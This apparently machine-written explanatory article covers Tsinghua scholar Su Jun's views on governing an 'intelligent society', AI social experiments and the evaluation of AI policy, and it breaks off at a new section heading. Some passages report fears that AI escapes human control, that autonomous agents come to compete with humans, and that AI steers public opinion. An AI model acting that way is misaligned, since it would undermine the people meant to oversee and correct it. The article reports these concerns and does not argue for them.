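# Su Jun on How China Should Govern AI and Evaluate Its AI Policy

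## Who Su Jun is and where these views were published

Su Jun (苏竣) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Since 2019, Su has argued that China should study how artificial intelligence affects people and institutions, and use the findings to correct its policies. Su wants this done through AI social experiments, in which researchers follow what happens to people and organisations when AI enters a real setting such as a school or a city office. Su uses the term "intelligent society" (智能社会) for the society now taking shape after the industrial one. China's science ministry wrote AI social experiments into its guidelines in 2019, and in 2021 a group of ministries chose 92 places and institutions to test how an intelligent society might be governed.

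### A career in science policy

Su studied science and technology policy before turning to AI. Tsinghua University lists a doctorate from Xi'an Jiaotong University. An undated biography, Tsinghua University's *SU Jun*, also lists a stay at Harvard's Belfer Center under the policy scholar Lewis Branscomb, work on energy innovation, and a textbook on science and technology policy that many Chinese universities use. In 2004 Su won an award for research that fed into China's national science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020, so Su was familiar with advising on national plans long before the AI proposal. Su was also already familiar with policy evaluation, which means judging a policy by its measured effects. Tsinghua University's *Su Jun* (2020) lists a graduate course on designing and evaluating public policy.

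Su's posts have changed over the years, and it is unclear whether Su still directs Tsinghua University's think tank centre. A newspaper byline gave Su that title in December 2019, although the university's biography of May 2020 described the centre as still in preparation. Tsinghua University's *Joint Institute for Intelligent Society* (2024) also lists Su as the centre's director. The most recent source is Xiao's (2026) report for Guangming Online, *第五届智能社会发展与治理论坛举办 聚焦人工智能社会治理*, on a forum that Tsinghua held in October 2026. The report introduces Su as professor, chair of the academic committee of the School of Public Policy and Management, and head of the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (智能社会治理研究院), but does not mention the think tank post.

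Tsinghua founded the Institute for Intelligent Society Governance in 2019 to bring together research on the subject from across the university. Su also heads the similarly named Joint Institute for Intelligent Society, which Tsinghua set up in 2023 with the Range company (润泽). Range runs data centres that supply computing power to the AI industry, so its sales grow with the use of AI, and it is also a partner in research on how AI affects society. Its chair, Zhou Chaonan (周超男), has co-edited one book with Su and co-written another, and in 2025 announced plans for a fund at Tsinghua to support teachers and students in the field. No source reports that Range influenced a finding, but the tie is relevant when Su and Zhou present cases in which AI has done good.

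### What "intelligent society" means

The fullest definition of an intelligent society is in *智能社会研究* ("Research on Intelligent Society"), which Su and Zhou edited and Tsinghua University Press published in 2026. Its opening chapter describes a new form of society and stage of development in which people use intelligent technologies widely, "carbon-based" and "silicon-based" intelligence (living minds and machines) develop together, and society as a whole becomes highly intelligent. The last part is nearly circular, but the chapter is better at explaining how such a society comes about. Sensors and databases first turn activity into data and make single processes more efficient. Networks then connect the separate systems. Algorithms and large models build on both and begin to analyse and decide without a person directing each step. The chapter treats this as the point at which a digital and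 networked society becomes an intelligent one.

This is also why Su's group rejects the more common phrase "smart society" (智慧社会) in the chapter, tracing it to IBM's 2008 "Smart Planet" slogan. Part of the argument is wordplay, since both characters of 智慧 mean cleverness, while the second character of 智能 can also suggest enabling. The substantive argument is that "smart" describes a quick and clever society, whereas the group wants a word for one in which technology is no longer just an aid and can think independently of people.

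Su and his colleagues do not always define "intelligent society" in the same way. *迈向智能社会* (Su and Wei, 2025), which Su wrote with Wei Yuming (魏钰明) of the same institute, describes a society in which AI is the dominant technology and productive force. In a speech reported in 京报网's *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), Ru Peng (汝鹏), a professor at Su's school and sometimes his co-author, said that an intelligent society is by definition centred on the people. Under Ru's definition, an AI-driven society that treated people badly would not count as an intelligent society. Su's stated goal of an "intelligent society with human warmth" (有人文温度的智能社会) makes more sense if an intelligent society can lack that warmth.

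In the first chapter of the 2026 book, the authors also claim that they named the present form of society in 2019, and that a public call that spring was the first formal statement of the concept in its full meaning. They acknowledge in a footnote that the State Council, China's cabinet, had listed "building an intelligent society" among the tasks of its AI plan of July 2017, and that Japan's government had written of a "super-smart society" in January 2016. But they argue that earlier texts mostly meant the use of intelligent technology as a tool for governing society.

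The 2017 plan partly supports this. Long extracts appear in *智慧教育资讯* (2022), a newsletter from 教育部教育信息化战略研究基地（北京）, a research base of the education ministry. Under the heading of a safe and convenient intelligent society, the government promises to bring AI into public administration, the courts, city management and environmental protection, which is indeed government by means of AI. But elsewhere in the plan it warns that AI may change the structure of employment, strain law and ethics, and invade privacy. The government was therefore using the term "intelligent society" and raising many of the same concerns two years before Su's group. The group can fairly claim to have connected the term with those concerns, making "intelligent society" something to be studied and governed in its own right. Su and Wei later expressed the idea in a pun that moves a single Chinese particle, calling for a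 shift from "intelligent social governance" (智能的社会治理) to "the governance of an intelligent society" (智能社会的治理).

### From a scholars' call to national policy

According to the 2026 book, one of its authors brought together nine other scholars in the spring of 2019 to call for carrying out AI social experiments and exploring a Chinese path to governing an intelligent society. The chapter does not name the organiser, but it was almost certainly Su, who used the wording of the call as the title of a 2021 article.

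Government policy moved in the same direction within months. In August 2019 the science ministry issued guidelines for AI pilot zones, where local governments try out AI technology and policy ahead of the rest of the country. It revised them in September 2020. One task in the guidelines is to run AI social experiments, which are long-term, interdisciplinary studies that record how AI affects individuals, organisations and society. In September 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission, the education ministry and other departments chose 10 general experimental bases and 82 specialised ones that each cover a single field, such as education or urban management. That December a national plan for information technology added a programme of experiments in medicine, city management, elderly care, the environment,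 education and risk prevention.

Pingding, a county in Shanxi province, was chosen in 2021 as one of the first ten bases for urban management and opened its base on 30 June 2022, according to China Daily's *Pingding founds national smart social governance experimental base* (2022). The first plans that the newspaper mentions are for gathering and sharing data, which is ordinary smart-city work that a county can do without measuring how AI affects its residents. Su told a United Nations meeting that by June 2025 the programme of bases covered more than 2,000 uses of AI and about 30,000 participants. These figures do not include how many of the uses had been studied as experiments.

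People close to the project tend to speak as if the scholars' call for social experiments led to national policy. Xiao reports that at the 2026 forum Wang Qinmin (王钦敏), a former vice-chair of China's national political advisory body, said the idea had gradually gone from an academic initiative to national policy. Wang is not a member of Su's group, but he was a guest at the event, which Su's institute had co-organised. Su and the information scholar Huang Cui (黄萃), then at Zhejiang University, were more careful in December 2019. They wrote that researchers at Tsinghua, Zhejiang and elsewhere had been the first to propose long-term, wide-ranging and multidisciplinary experiments. They then reported that the science ministry had made social experiments an important task of the pilot zones, but did not say that the proposal had led to the ministry's decision.

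The timing and language both fit, since the ministry also asked for "long-cycle" research across disciplines. But the passages of the guidelines that the newsletter reprints do not credit Su or Tsinghua. Xi Jinping had also told the Politburo in October 2018, before the ministry's call, that China should pool many disciplines to study the legal, ethical and social problems of AI. Most likely, the leadership already wanted such research, and Su's group influenced the policy by offering a method at the right moment rather than by writing it.

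The group's role in carrying out the policy is better documented. Tsinghua runs one of the education bases. Its page on Hao Sun, an assistant professor who works with Su, lists completed projects on AI social experiments under a national science and technology programme. Ru Peng is secretary-general of a working group that China's standards authority approved in 2023. The working group has since published five national standards, some of them on AI social experiments. Other developments came after the 2019 call but have no visible connection to it. In August 2025, the State Council set the goal that China should fully enter a new stage of intelligent economy and intelligent society by 2035. The wording includes the group's favourite term, but the State Council had used it before the group did.

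### The writings

Su's views on AI appear in newspaper articles, journals, books and speeches, and most of the longer texts have a second author. The earliest is the article with Huang Cui, published on 26 December 2019 in Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper that many academics and officials read. It sets out the goal of a society with human warmth and the case for social experiments, but presents no results. The newsletter reprinted it in 2022 under a headline that named only Su, so readers may not realize that Huang co-wrote it.

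Su then published two short pieces as sole author. The first repeats the wording of the 2019 call and appeared in the last 2021 issue of *Chinese Public Administration* (中国行政管理), an academic journal. At two pages, it is closer to a manifesto than a study. The second, published in 2022, is a six-page piece on evidence-based governance (循证治理), which means making and revising policy based on systematic findings about its effects. It appeared in the first issue of the journal *智能社会研究*, which is separate from the 2026 book of the same name.

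Su and Huang then wrote a book on the theory and methods of social experiments, which Tsinghua University Press published in 2023. The article with Wei Yuming, in the first 2025 issue of Northwest University's social science journal, is the broadest academic statement of these views. It covers topics from the economic effects of AI to its energy demand, and it presents social experiments as the leading example of experimentalist governance (实验主义治理), in which governments act, review the result and adjust.

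The 2026 book covers much of the same ground at greater length. It is an edited volume, subtitled "academic frontiers and development trends" (学术前沿与发展趋势), and includes a chapter on game addiction by Su and Hao Sun. The opening chapter presents its views as those of the book's authors collectively and cites Su's earlier work very often. It is good evidence of what the group thinks, but its statements are best attributed to the book because Su may not have written every sentence.

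The most recent sources are two speeches. In June 2025 Su spoke at the UN's Internet Governance Forum to present a collection of ten Chinese case studies, compiled with Zhou Chaonan, which Su said Springer would publish the following year. Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025) has a rough transcript, which misspells Zhou's name and gives what must be "gig economy" as "G-Economy". Only Xiao's summary is available for the speech of 17 October 2026. According to the summary, Su named five features of the intelligent society and ten major problems, including filter bubbles, the power of platforms and the minds of machines. The summary does not include the reasoning behind the list.

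Su reports measured effects of technology mostly in a separate set of articles, written with Hao Sun, Ru Peng and others for Chinese academic journals. These articles examine how online games affect teenagers' mental health and their hopes for their own education, and whether government services on mobile phones make migrants more willing to settle in a city. Su wants China to ask the same kind of empirical questions about AI, though the technologies in these articles were already part of everyday life.

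## What Su thinks AI puts at risk, and the society Su wants

### Two fears

In a 2019 article, reprinted in the Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base's *Smart Education Newsletter* (2022), Su and Huang expect AI to free people from dangerous, tedious and repetitive work, both mental and physical. They suggest that it could end the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat, and so make something like a utopia possible. But they also cite the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who wrote that science had opened the way both to a better life and to the destruction of humanity. They think AI strengthens both possibilities.

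Su and Huang sort people's worries about AI into two kinds. One is that humans will lose control of the technology, and the other is that it will remake the structure and order of society. They spend five sentences on loss of control, nearly all of them about what other people think. Stephen Hawking said AI might be the last great event in human history, and Elon Musk rated it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to Su and Huang, both men feared that robots able to decide as humans do would escape control and then enslave or exterminate humanity. In the Chinese science-fiction film *The Wandering Earth*, an astronaut suspects a space station's control system of defecting. Su and Huang give their own view only in a sentence about this scene, which they say reflects a danger "we may face".

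Su and Huang give about as much space to the fear for society, but they state more of it in their own voice. They start with Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures (创新工场), who believes the real threat is AI's effect on work and on how people create and share wealth. They then say, without attributing it to Lee, that robots will replace many workers, jobs may vanish at every level from manufacturing to services, and wealth will quickly gather in a few hands, followed by serious hardship and political trouble.

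Elsewhere in the article, Su and Huang clearly worry more about harm to society than about losing control of AI. They list five dangers that China should prevent while AI use is still at an early stage: mass unemployment and loss of ability (失业失能), a wider gap in wealth, a deeper digital divide, a stagnant cultural and inner life, and AI out of control. Loss of control comes last and is the only one that is not about society. Their remedies also focus more on society. They want developers to consider ethics from the earliest research onwards and scholars to study how AI affects society, but they propose no technique for keeping a powerful system under control.

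### What "human warmth" includes

Su and Huang link these dangers to their goal with an argument about decisions. Earlier machines took over labour, but AI can also think and decide. In their view, this ability sets humans apart from animals and made civilisation possible. When people decide, they draw on feeling as well as reason, and weigh ethics, values and culture against efficiency. Su and Huang ask whether machines that decide in people's place can do the same. If machines cannot, a society could become steadily more efficient while losing much of what people valued in it.

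This works best as a warning about automated decisions. A welfare office that hands its cases to a machine may get faster answers but lose the official who would have made an exception, though many officials never make one. It explains the other dangers on the list less well, because a machine with excellent moral judgement could still put people out of work while its owners kept the profits. So considerate machines would not be enough, and Su and Huang's goal also includes fair institutions.

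Their society with "human warmth" would have more efficient production, but also a richer inner life, a deeper culture, fairer institutions and more inclusive care for people. The article gives no way to tell whether a society has enough warmth, and no rule for which of these goods should take priority when, for example, a fairer arrangement is also slower.

The official phrase "people-centred" (以人为本) sounds similar, but the government's expert committee on AI governance gave it more definite content. Its ethics norms of September 2021 paired the phrase with respect for human rights and put the public interest first. Human warmth describes what a good society is like to live in, but the norms also spell out what individuals can demand: informed consent to the use of their data, a choice about whether to accept an AI service, and the right to leave it at any time. Su and Huang's article does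 not use the words "people-centred", "privacy" or "rights", although the committee had already listed respect for privacy among its principles in June 2019.

The two vocabularies have since become more alike. At a UN forum in December 2024, Long Kai, an official of China's internet regulator, also spoke of a "humanistic" intelligent society, according to the English captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Award Event 34 Launch of 2024 White Paper on Intelligent Society Governance* (2024). Long's version began with AI models, infrastructure and industry, then turned to the digital divide and personal privacy, while Su and Huang's was mostly about culture, fairness and care. A national guide to standards for the intelligent society, *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025), lists "people-centred, safeguarding rights and interests" as its second principle, after well-being and harmony. Tsinghua has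 taken part in research on such standards, but that does not show that the wording came from Su.

### Five features of an intelligent society

In later work, Su describes the dangers through five features of the intelligent society. These features come from Su's article with Wei Yuming in *Towards an Intelligent Society* (Su and Wei, 2025), and the opening chapter of the 2026 book explains how each one affects people.

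Because collecting, storing and spreading information costs so little, people have more of it than they can take in. Recommendation algorithms confine them to "information cocoons" (信息茧房), where they mostly see what they already like or believe. The authors blame these cocoons for polarisation, and they expect false information and AI's own errors to lead to a "post-truth" era. Feedback also becomes instant, which stimulates the brain's reward circuits. Fragments of experience then crowd out slow thought, and people drift from stable relationships towards whatever satisfies them immediately. The authors think this may make society as a whole less rational.

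The third feature is that AI reshapes cognition. The chapter's examples are rather mixed. AI-made works strain a copyright system designed for human authors, and life online produces values and norms that differ from those of the physical world.

The fourth feature, the dissolving of organisations, causes the most concrete harm. Platform companies create large numbers of flexible jobs, such as delivery work. In China the traditional employer, the "work unit" (单位), also tied people to society and regulated their behaviour. Flexible work brings efficiency and freedom, but it weakens that tie and leaves workers with too little social insurance.

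The last feature is the new power of people at the margins. Scattered groups can find each other online and mobilise as never before, which upsets an order that elites used to dominate. The authors name no one in particular as harmed by this change. Su also sounded neutral about it at the UN forum of June 2025. In Digital Watch's transcript, Su describes weak voices that gather online and gain influence, then turns to "this uncertainty and risk" in general. Whether the change is dangerous depends a good deal on who these groups are and what they want.

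The chapter gives no measurements for any of the five. Several of them also fit the internet before generative AI, when feeds, delivery platforms and online campaigns were already common. The list is therefore a plausible description of how people live now, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from AI and how much from the business models of the companies that use it.

### Jobs

Mass unemployment was first on the list in 2019 but is not among the five features. When it comes to work, Su now worries mostly about people whose jobs lack the protection that jobs used to provide.

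Chinese discussion of employment in 2026 partly supports this change of emphasis. Caixin Global's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026) cites research that finds the effects on jobs to be "phased and structural" rather than simple mass unemployment. AI creates work as well as replacing it. White-collar workers in knowledge-intensive jobs suffer first, and employers demand more of junior applicants in occupations that are more exposed to AI.

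The economist Cai Fang (蔡昉) is more worried. In Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, Cai argues that AI already performs many white-collar tasks about as well as the average person and has begun to displace young people with only entry-level skills and older people who cannot keep up with digital tools. Both groups already had trouble finding work. Caixin Global reports Cai's finding that employment in China follows an inverted U by age, lowest among the young and the old.

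The 2019 article has so far been wrong if read as a forecast of imminent mass unemployment. It was more accurate about inequality, since the losses are falling on people with the fewest resources. It also led readers to expect relief from drudgery, but the early damage has been to office work and the junior posts in which people learn a profession. It is still unclear whether the larger fear will come true. Cai expects displacement to spread from average skills to the highest levels of expertise, with a further wave when AI combines with robots and agents.

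### Trust, authority and control

The 2026 book also examines what holds a society together in more depth than the 2019 article. It argues that AI has ended the human monopoly on producing knowledge and so changed how people pass knowledge on and check it. Because AI can converse like a person, people find it harder to know whom or what they are trusting. AI could then become an authority in its own right. It might steer opinion or interfere in decisions, shape what people believe, and challenge the existing system of government.

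The authors picture society as a network of people, organisations and AI agents, in which a participant who holds key data or a core algorithm can have more influence than someone of higher formal rank. They see technology giants gaining power in this way while traditional authorities lose it. They count AI agents as social actors too. People build the agents, but training may give them considerable autonomy, and perhaps even the strength to compete with humans. The authors conclude that society may have to redefine the responsibilities of each kind of actor and the ethical rules that apply to it.

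Su returns here to loss of control, in a different form from the robot uprising discussed in 2019. Su and Wei consider a future in which AI acts as an independent party, and they expect clashes of values, economic disorder and a society too complex to manage. People could lose control gradually there, as they hand over more decisions and come to rely on systems they cannot check. The 2026 book also mentions, citing Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, that AI may raise the risk of nuclear war.

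Su has become more insistent about the danger but not much more specific. At the UN forum in 2024 Su spoke of "unpredictable risk", and in 2025 Su declared that people must not become slaves of technology. The book's passage on autonomous agents discusses the social rules such agents would require without explaining how an agent would come to compete with humans or what would stop it. Those rules matter, but the passage assumes that people will still be able to set them.

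### Social order and individual rights

Many of these harms, such as polarisation, weaker authority and a society that is hard to manage, are harms to order. This invites a common criticism of Chinese AI policy as a whole, that it protects social order more firmly than it protects individuals. Wang (2026) makes this case in detail in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers and users to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion of state power. China's 2025 action plan for global AI governance urges privacy protection but does not address free expression or access to information. Wang also points to the use of algorithms to police ethnic minorities, which is hard to reconcile with official language about inclusive AI.

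Wang is writing about the government and does not mention Su, so the objection applies to Su only as far as Su's own texts share the fault. They partly do, because the 2019 article and the account of the five features attribute the danger to machines, platforms and concentrated wealth, and do not mention a government using AI to watch or silence people. The 2026 book lists AI's challenge to the existing system of government as a problem, although someone who cares most about free expression might welcome some such challenges.

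Su speaks of privacy and dignity in later texts. In the 2025 speech, Su said that AI "tests the boundary of privacy, ethics, and our core values" and wanted research to help preserve human dignity. The book mentions privacy several times, but always in a list with other concerns such as ethics, law or property. None of these passages includes a right that a person could assert against a company or an official, so Su offers less on this point than the government committee's 2021 norms.

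The book's proposal to monitor AI's benefits and risks in real time, using physical sensors and "social sensing" (社会感知), could make the problem worse. Privacy is one of the things the monitoring would track, but that passage does not discuss how the monitoring itself would affect privacy.

Chinese scholars have raised a similar problem about the social experiments that Su promotes. In *Ethical Concerns on Social Experiments of Artificial Intelligence*, Yu and Li (2023) accept that the experiments can help control risk. But they warn that because the subjects are people, the experiments may invade privacy, deceive participants or do wrong for the sake of a good result. They want an ethical framework designed for such experiments. In both UN speeches, Su gave the size of the national programme but did not say whether the participants had consented.

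## How evidence and evaluation should guide AI policy

### The procedure and the reasons for it

Su wants governments to find out what AI does to people while governments can still change how society uses it. In 2019, Su and Huang proposed studying these effects through social experiments, in which the arrival of a new policy or technology creates conditions close to those of an ideal experiment. An organisation introduces AI in a real setting on a small scale. Researchers then follow the affected people and organisations over a long period and estimate how much of the change AI caused. The government uses the results to revise technical standards, rules and social policy. It has to keep assessing AI's effects, because new problems will appear as the technology spreads.

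The main reason for starting early is lock-in, the point after which a technology is so widely built into society that its course is very hard to change. For example, a city that has closed its staffed counters cannot easily reopen them, even if a study later finds that some residents were better off with them. In 2019 Su and Huang believed that AI had not yet reached this point. They also argued that starting small would let researchers identify AI's harms without exposing all of society to them.

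The argument about timing has weakened since then. The 2026 book still places the intelligent society at an early stage, but it also claims that generative AI has completely remade the face of society. If so, it is too late to study chatbots before they spread, and experiments can only help limit the damage. The argument still applies to courts, hospitals and welfare offices, which adopt AI one institution at a time and can still decide against using it.

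Starting small has a drawback too, because some of the dangers that worry Su appear only at a large scale. A trial in one company can show whether AI replaces its clerks, but not what happens to clerks' wages when every company does the same.

Su and Huang cite the Hawthorne studies as a precedent, which they describe as large social experiments on how people thought and behaved after entering industrial society. Researchers ran them in the 1920s and early 1930s at a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, where they varied the lighting, rest breaks and other conditions and recorded the workers' output. The studies are now best known for the "Hawthorne effect", the idea that people behave differently because they know someone is studying them. Later researchers have disputed how large the effect was at the factory, but it could also influence studies of AI. Clerks who know that a university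 is watching may take more care with a new system than they would a year later. Long observation helps, and so does a comparison group that researchers watch just as closely.

### An invented example

Suppose a city wants to know whether AI improves its service halls, where residents apply for benefits and permits. Some halls adopt an AI system that checks forms and directs people to counters, and the others do not. Researchers record the average wait and the share of older residents who complete their applications, both before the change and a year after it.

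| | Halls with AI | Other halls | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 30 → 18 minutes | 30 → 27 minutes | 9 minutes saved |
| Older residents' completed applications | 80% → 70% | 80% → 79% | 9 points lost |

The wait falls by 12 minutes in the halls with AI, but it also falls by 3 minutes in the others, perhaps because fewer people applied that year. The effect of AI is the difference, 9 minutes. Similarly, the share of applications that older residents complete falls by 10 percentage points with AI and by 1 point without it, so AI lowers that share by 9 points. For every 1,000 applications older residents start, about 90 fewer are completed because of AI.

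A city that looked only at the average wait would report a success. The shorter wait and the lost benefits may be connected, since a queue gets shorter when some people give up. The city can't tell from these numbers whether a shorter wait for most people is worth a lost benefit for a few, but it can use them to find what to fix. It might keep the AI system, reopen a staffed counter for people who struggle with it, and measure both outcomes again.

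This method assumes that without AI both groups of halls would have changed by the same amount. If the best-run halls adopted AI first, good management could account for part of the 9 minutes. Using a lottery to choose which halls adopt AI first would reduce this problem.

The study also needs enough participants. Even a simple comparison needs about 370 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between completion rates of 70% and 79% by the usual statistical standard. Su's figures for June 2025 average about 15 participants for each use of AI in the national programme. If these are the people researchers studied, many of the trials were probably too small to detect a loss of this size.

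Chinese researchers have made the same kind of comparison with real data, though not as part of Su's programme. Chu and Tang (2022), in *Mechanism study on how smart city construction can improve the government's social governance ability*, compared smart-city pilots with other cities, using data on 208 cities from 2005 to 2020. They estimated that being a pilot raised a city's score on an index of governing capacity by 102% on average, with larger gains in cities that were bigger, richer and more open to the outside world. Some of this remarkably large effect may reflect which cities the government picked. Better governing capacity also does not necessarily leave residents better off.

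### Who evaluates, when and by what criteria

Su is clearer about what to evaluate than about who should do it. The 2026 book draws its criteria largely from Su's article *Evidence-Based Research on Intelligent Society Governance by Social Experiments* (2022). Under these criteria, researchers should separate out AI's benefits and risks for social order, the economy, the environment, human safety, property and privacy, life and health, and organisational change. The book also calls for research on how AI can best improve public services, company management and daily life. These criteria would cover both results in the service halls but do not indicate which should count for more.

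Su and Huang want assessment to continue for as long as AI keeps causing new social problems. In their view, regular assessment would help the government improve its standards for data, algorithms and the responsibilities of those who use them, and so keep a balance between "risk-taking" institutions, which the market leads, and "safety-oriented" ones, which put people and society first. But the 2019 article does not name a body to carry out the assessment, or explain how bad a result would have to be before the government stopped a project.

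The 2026 book also argues that government orders and prohibitions may stop working in an intelligent society, citing Su's textbook on science and technology policy. That is a good reason to check whether policies work, but it doesn't settle who should check them.

The people who run a project usually want it to succeed, so it matters who evaluates it. The education researcher Tong Lili (童莉莉) addresses this in an article on education experiments, published in the same newsletter that reprinted Su and Huang's article. Tong wants an independent third party to organise such experiments and wants participants to know they are taking part.

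### The official guide to experiments

The 2025 guide to standards, *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）*, turns the general idea into a procedure. China's internet and market regulators released it jointly on 10 June 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Local governments, universities and companies may use it as a reference but do not have to.

The guide sorts the effects of AI into three levels. At the individual level, researchers might study whether face recognition makes people feel safer, or whether online games strain family relationships. They can use records of behaviour as well as surveys of how happy and secure people feel. At the organisational level, they can measure the efficiency, product quality and speed of response to change of places such as schools, hospitals, banks and factories. At the societal level, they look at how well the government makes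 decisions and provides services.

Many of the suggested measures cover what a government or company already wants to improve, such as sales, economic growth and the speed of official responses. The guide includes a measure of how evenly public services reach people, which could reveal the loss to older residents in the invented example. But its societal measures do not include wrong decisions or successful appeals. One of its examples compares sales before and after a company introduces recommendation algorithms. Using the same method in the service halls would overstate the time AI saved, giving 12 minutes instead of 9.

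The experimental procedure is stricter. In the first stage, the organisation that will use the AI, the researchers and the technology supplier plan the study together. They choose a typical setting, agree who does what, and prepare for ethical risks. In the second stage, researchers turn broad questions into things they can measure. To study how AI affects people's movements, for example, they might record which forms of transport people use. They then set up experimental and control groups, taking care to treat vulnerable people fairly, and collect data through observation, surveys and digital records.

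In the final stage, researchers turn the findings into proposed standards and policy advice, assess how well the experiment went, and report to "the relevant parties". This is the weakest part of the procedure, because the guide doesn't require researchers to publish their results or the government to respond to them. Nor does it require researchers to be independent of the organisation or company whose system they are studying, so a disappointing result could easily reach only the people it embarrasses.

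### What the experiments have produced

Tong also reports an experiment that fell well short of the procedure. Its name refers to the role of educational apps in reducing pupils' workload and making learning more efficient, but its stated goal was only to measure how practical and easy to use the apps' learning functions were. For three months, users tried 100 apps at a primary school in Guangzhou and a secondary school in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, while specialists ran automated tests. The testers scored the apps on 18 points covering their internal logic, performance under heavy use and design. Tong concluded that the apps did not clearly conflict with the principles of education. However, the testers measured the quality of the software, not the pupils' workload or learning, and Tong describes no comparison with pupils who did not use the apps.

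Su's recent evidence comes mainly from the ten case studies of the 2025 UN forum. Su used them to show how AI was bringing new energy to local communities and making people happier, according to IGF's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research (2025)* (2025). Such cases can show that AI sometimes helps and suggest how, but not how often, particularly if the editors chose them as good examples. The forum's report gives no estimate of AI's effect. The organisers also announced indicators for the social impact of generative AI, which could make future studies easier to compare.

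It is unclear whether any finding from the national experimental bases has changed a policy. The official guide describes standards as an important product of the experiments, and Ru Peng's working group has published five, but the guide does not link any of its rules to a particular finding. A school or city office may well have changed its practice after a trial without anyone reporting it nationally. Still, the central promise of Su's approach is that evidence will correct policy, and after seven years there should be a clear example.

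### Experiments on simulated people

Su also co-authored *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a society using AI agents in place of people. Large language models controlled the behaviour of more than 10,000 agents, which had about five million interactions with one another and their surroundings. The paper lists a Jun Su at Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, Su's own school, so this is almost certainly the same person. Su is fifteenth of sixteen authors, most of them from the electronic engineering department, and probably did not lead the technical work.

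The team used the simulator to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability. Simulation might be useful for testing policies such as basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, because real trials are expensive and take years. Researchers can introduce the payment in a simulated society, survey or interview the agents as if they were people, and compare the results with those of the same society without the payment. The government's December 2021 plan for information technology included a platform for very large simulations of society.

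Piao and colleagues report that their simulation's results agree with those of real experiments. This is encouraging, but the language models may have learned from published accounts of these or similar experiments. The evidence would be more convincing if the simulator correctly predicted the effects of a policy that no one had tried. Simulated people may also lack the difficulties that matter most. An agent playing an 80-year-old in a service hall can probably fill in a digital form without trouble, so the simulation could miss the loss that a real trial would reveal.

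Simulations are therefore better used to choose which policies to test than to replace the tests. *Experimental Methodology of Ethical Governance in Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, 2024) similarly treats computer simulations and social experiments as separate methods, each with its own uses.

### Consent and responsibility

Yu and Li point out that AI social experiments on real people, which are meant partly to solve ethical problems, can create new ones. Researchers often can't predict these problems, which makes consent difficult because they can't warn participants about harms they haven't foreseen. Full disclosure may also change how participants behave and spoil the result, which makes it tempting to deceive them.

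Yu and Li propose four principles from medical ethics: respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and act justly. These would rule out some convenient designs. For example, if every nearby hall uses the AI system, a resident who needs a benefit cannot freely refuse to take part, so the city would have to keep another way to apply.

The official guide partly addresses this. Its general principles include informed consent and alternatives for people who struggle with technology. But the consent principle covers using an AI product or service, which is different from agreeing to be a research subject. The guide's section on experiments calls only for "necessary" ethical review, without specifying which studies need it.

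Responsibility is another problem. Yu Ding and Li Zhengfeng (2024), who are not the Yu and Li above, describe four responsibility gaps in *Intelligence Social Experiments*. Suppose the AI system in a service hall wrongly rejects an application. The supplier, the hall and the researchers may each have caused only part of the error, so none is clearly to blame. The staff may be unable to explain the decision to the applicant, and officials may be unable to account for it to the public. And perhaps no one had a duty to prevent the error.

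Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which requires people to understand an AI system and be able to direct it, so that someone can reasonably be held responsible for what it does. This is hard to achieve in practice. For example, a clerk who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day has formal control but no time to exercise it.

In *Experimentalist Governance*, Xu (2026) proposes both protection for people's rights and exemptions from liability. Exemptions could encourage officials to try new systems and admit mistakes, but they could also leave the applicant without a remedy unless the city pays compensation regardless of fault.

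### When the evidence comes too late

Su wants long studies because some effects of AI take years to appear. But AI may change so quickly that everyone stops using a system before the study of it ends. The government chose the experimental bases in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. If a school had begun a five-year study of AI tutoring that autumn, it would have had precise results in 2026, but few people would still want to buy the software it had studied.

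Correcting a policy slowly does harm even when the technology changes little. Tong treats Singapore's system of sorting pupils by ability as an earlier social experiment. Singapore adopted the system in the late 1970s. It helped keep pupils in school but also stigmatized those in the lower groups. The education minister announced its end only in 2019, after it had shaped the schooling of a whole generation.

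The real-time monitoring Su proposed in 2022 is a partial answer. It can show within weeks that applications from older residents have suddenly fallen, but it cannot show that AI was the cause unless researchers also track similar halls without AI. Monitoring would therefore work best alongside an experiment that produces interim results the city can act on.

Researchers can also choose questions that will still matter after a particular product has been replaced. A finding about how one chatbot affects homework may be out of date within a year. The effects of removing staffed counters from a welfare office, or of pupils no longer writing their own first drafts, will matter whichever model is in use. Long studies are worthwhile for questions like these, but a short trial is usually better for a single product.

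### Scoring policies by their texts

Some research called policy evaluation does not measure policies' effects. In *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China's Artificial Intelligence Policies*, Zang, Ding and Li (2026) analysed 75 national and provincial documents issued up to December 2024. They divided the documents into 1,008 passages and classified these by policy goal and policy tool. They also scored each policy's strength from 1 to 5 by the rank of the issuing body, with national laws scoring highest and local government rules lowest.

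About 27% of the passages concerned the economy and another 27% social services and social order. Culture and ethics accounted for 16%, national security for 15% and the environment for 15%. Governments mostly used tools that increase the supply of AI, such as funding, infrastructure and training, which made up 57% of the total. Only 43 passages, or about 4%, dealt with laws and regulation.

These figures help show what governments pay attention to. They lend some support to Su's concern that China has put more effort into developing AI than into the human side of it, although a count of passages cannot show how much money or work went into each goal. The strength scores are harder to interpret, because a national law that officials ignore would score higher than a local rule that they enforce.

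The method also can't show whether a policy works. A plan to put AI in every service hall would count towards the social goal even if older residents then completed fewer applications. Zang and colleagues themselves recommend that governments monitor how policies work in different regions, evaluate the results and revise the policies.

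## The kind of regulation Su favours, compared with Western approaches

### The balance between risk and safety

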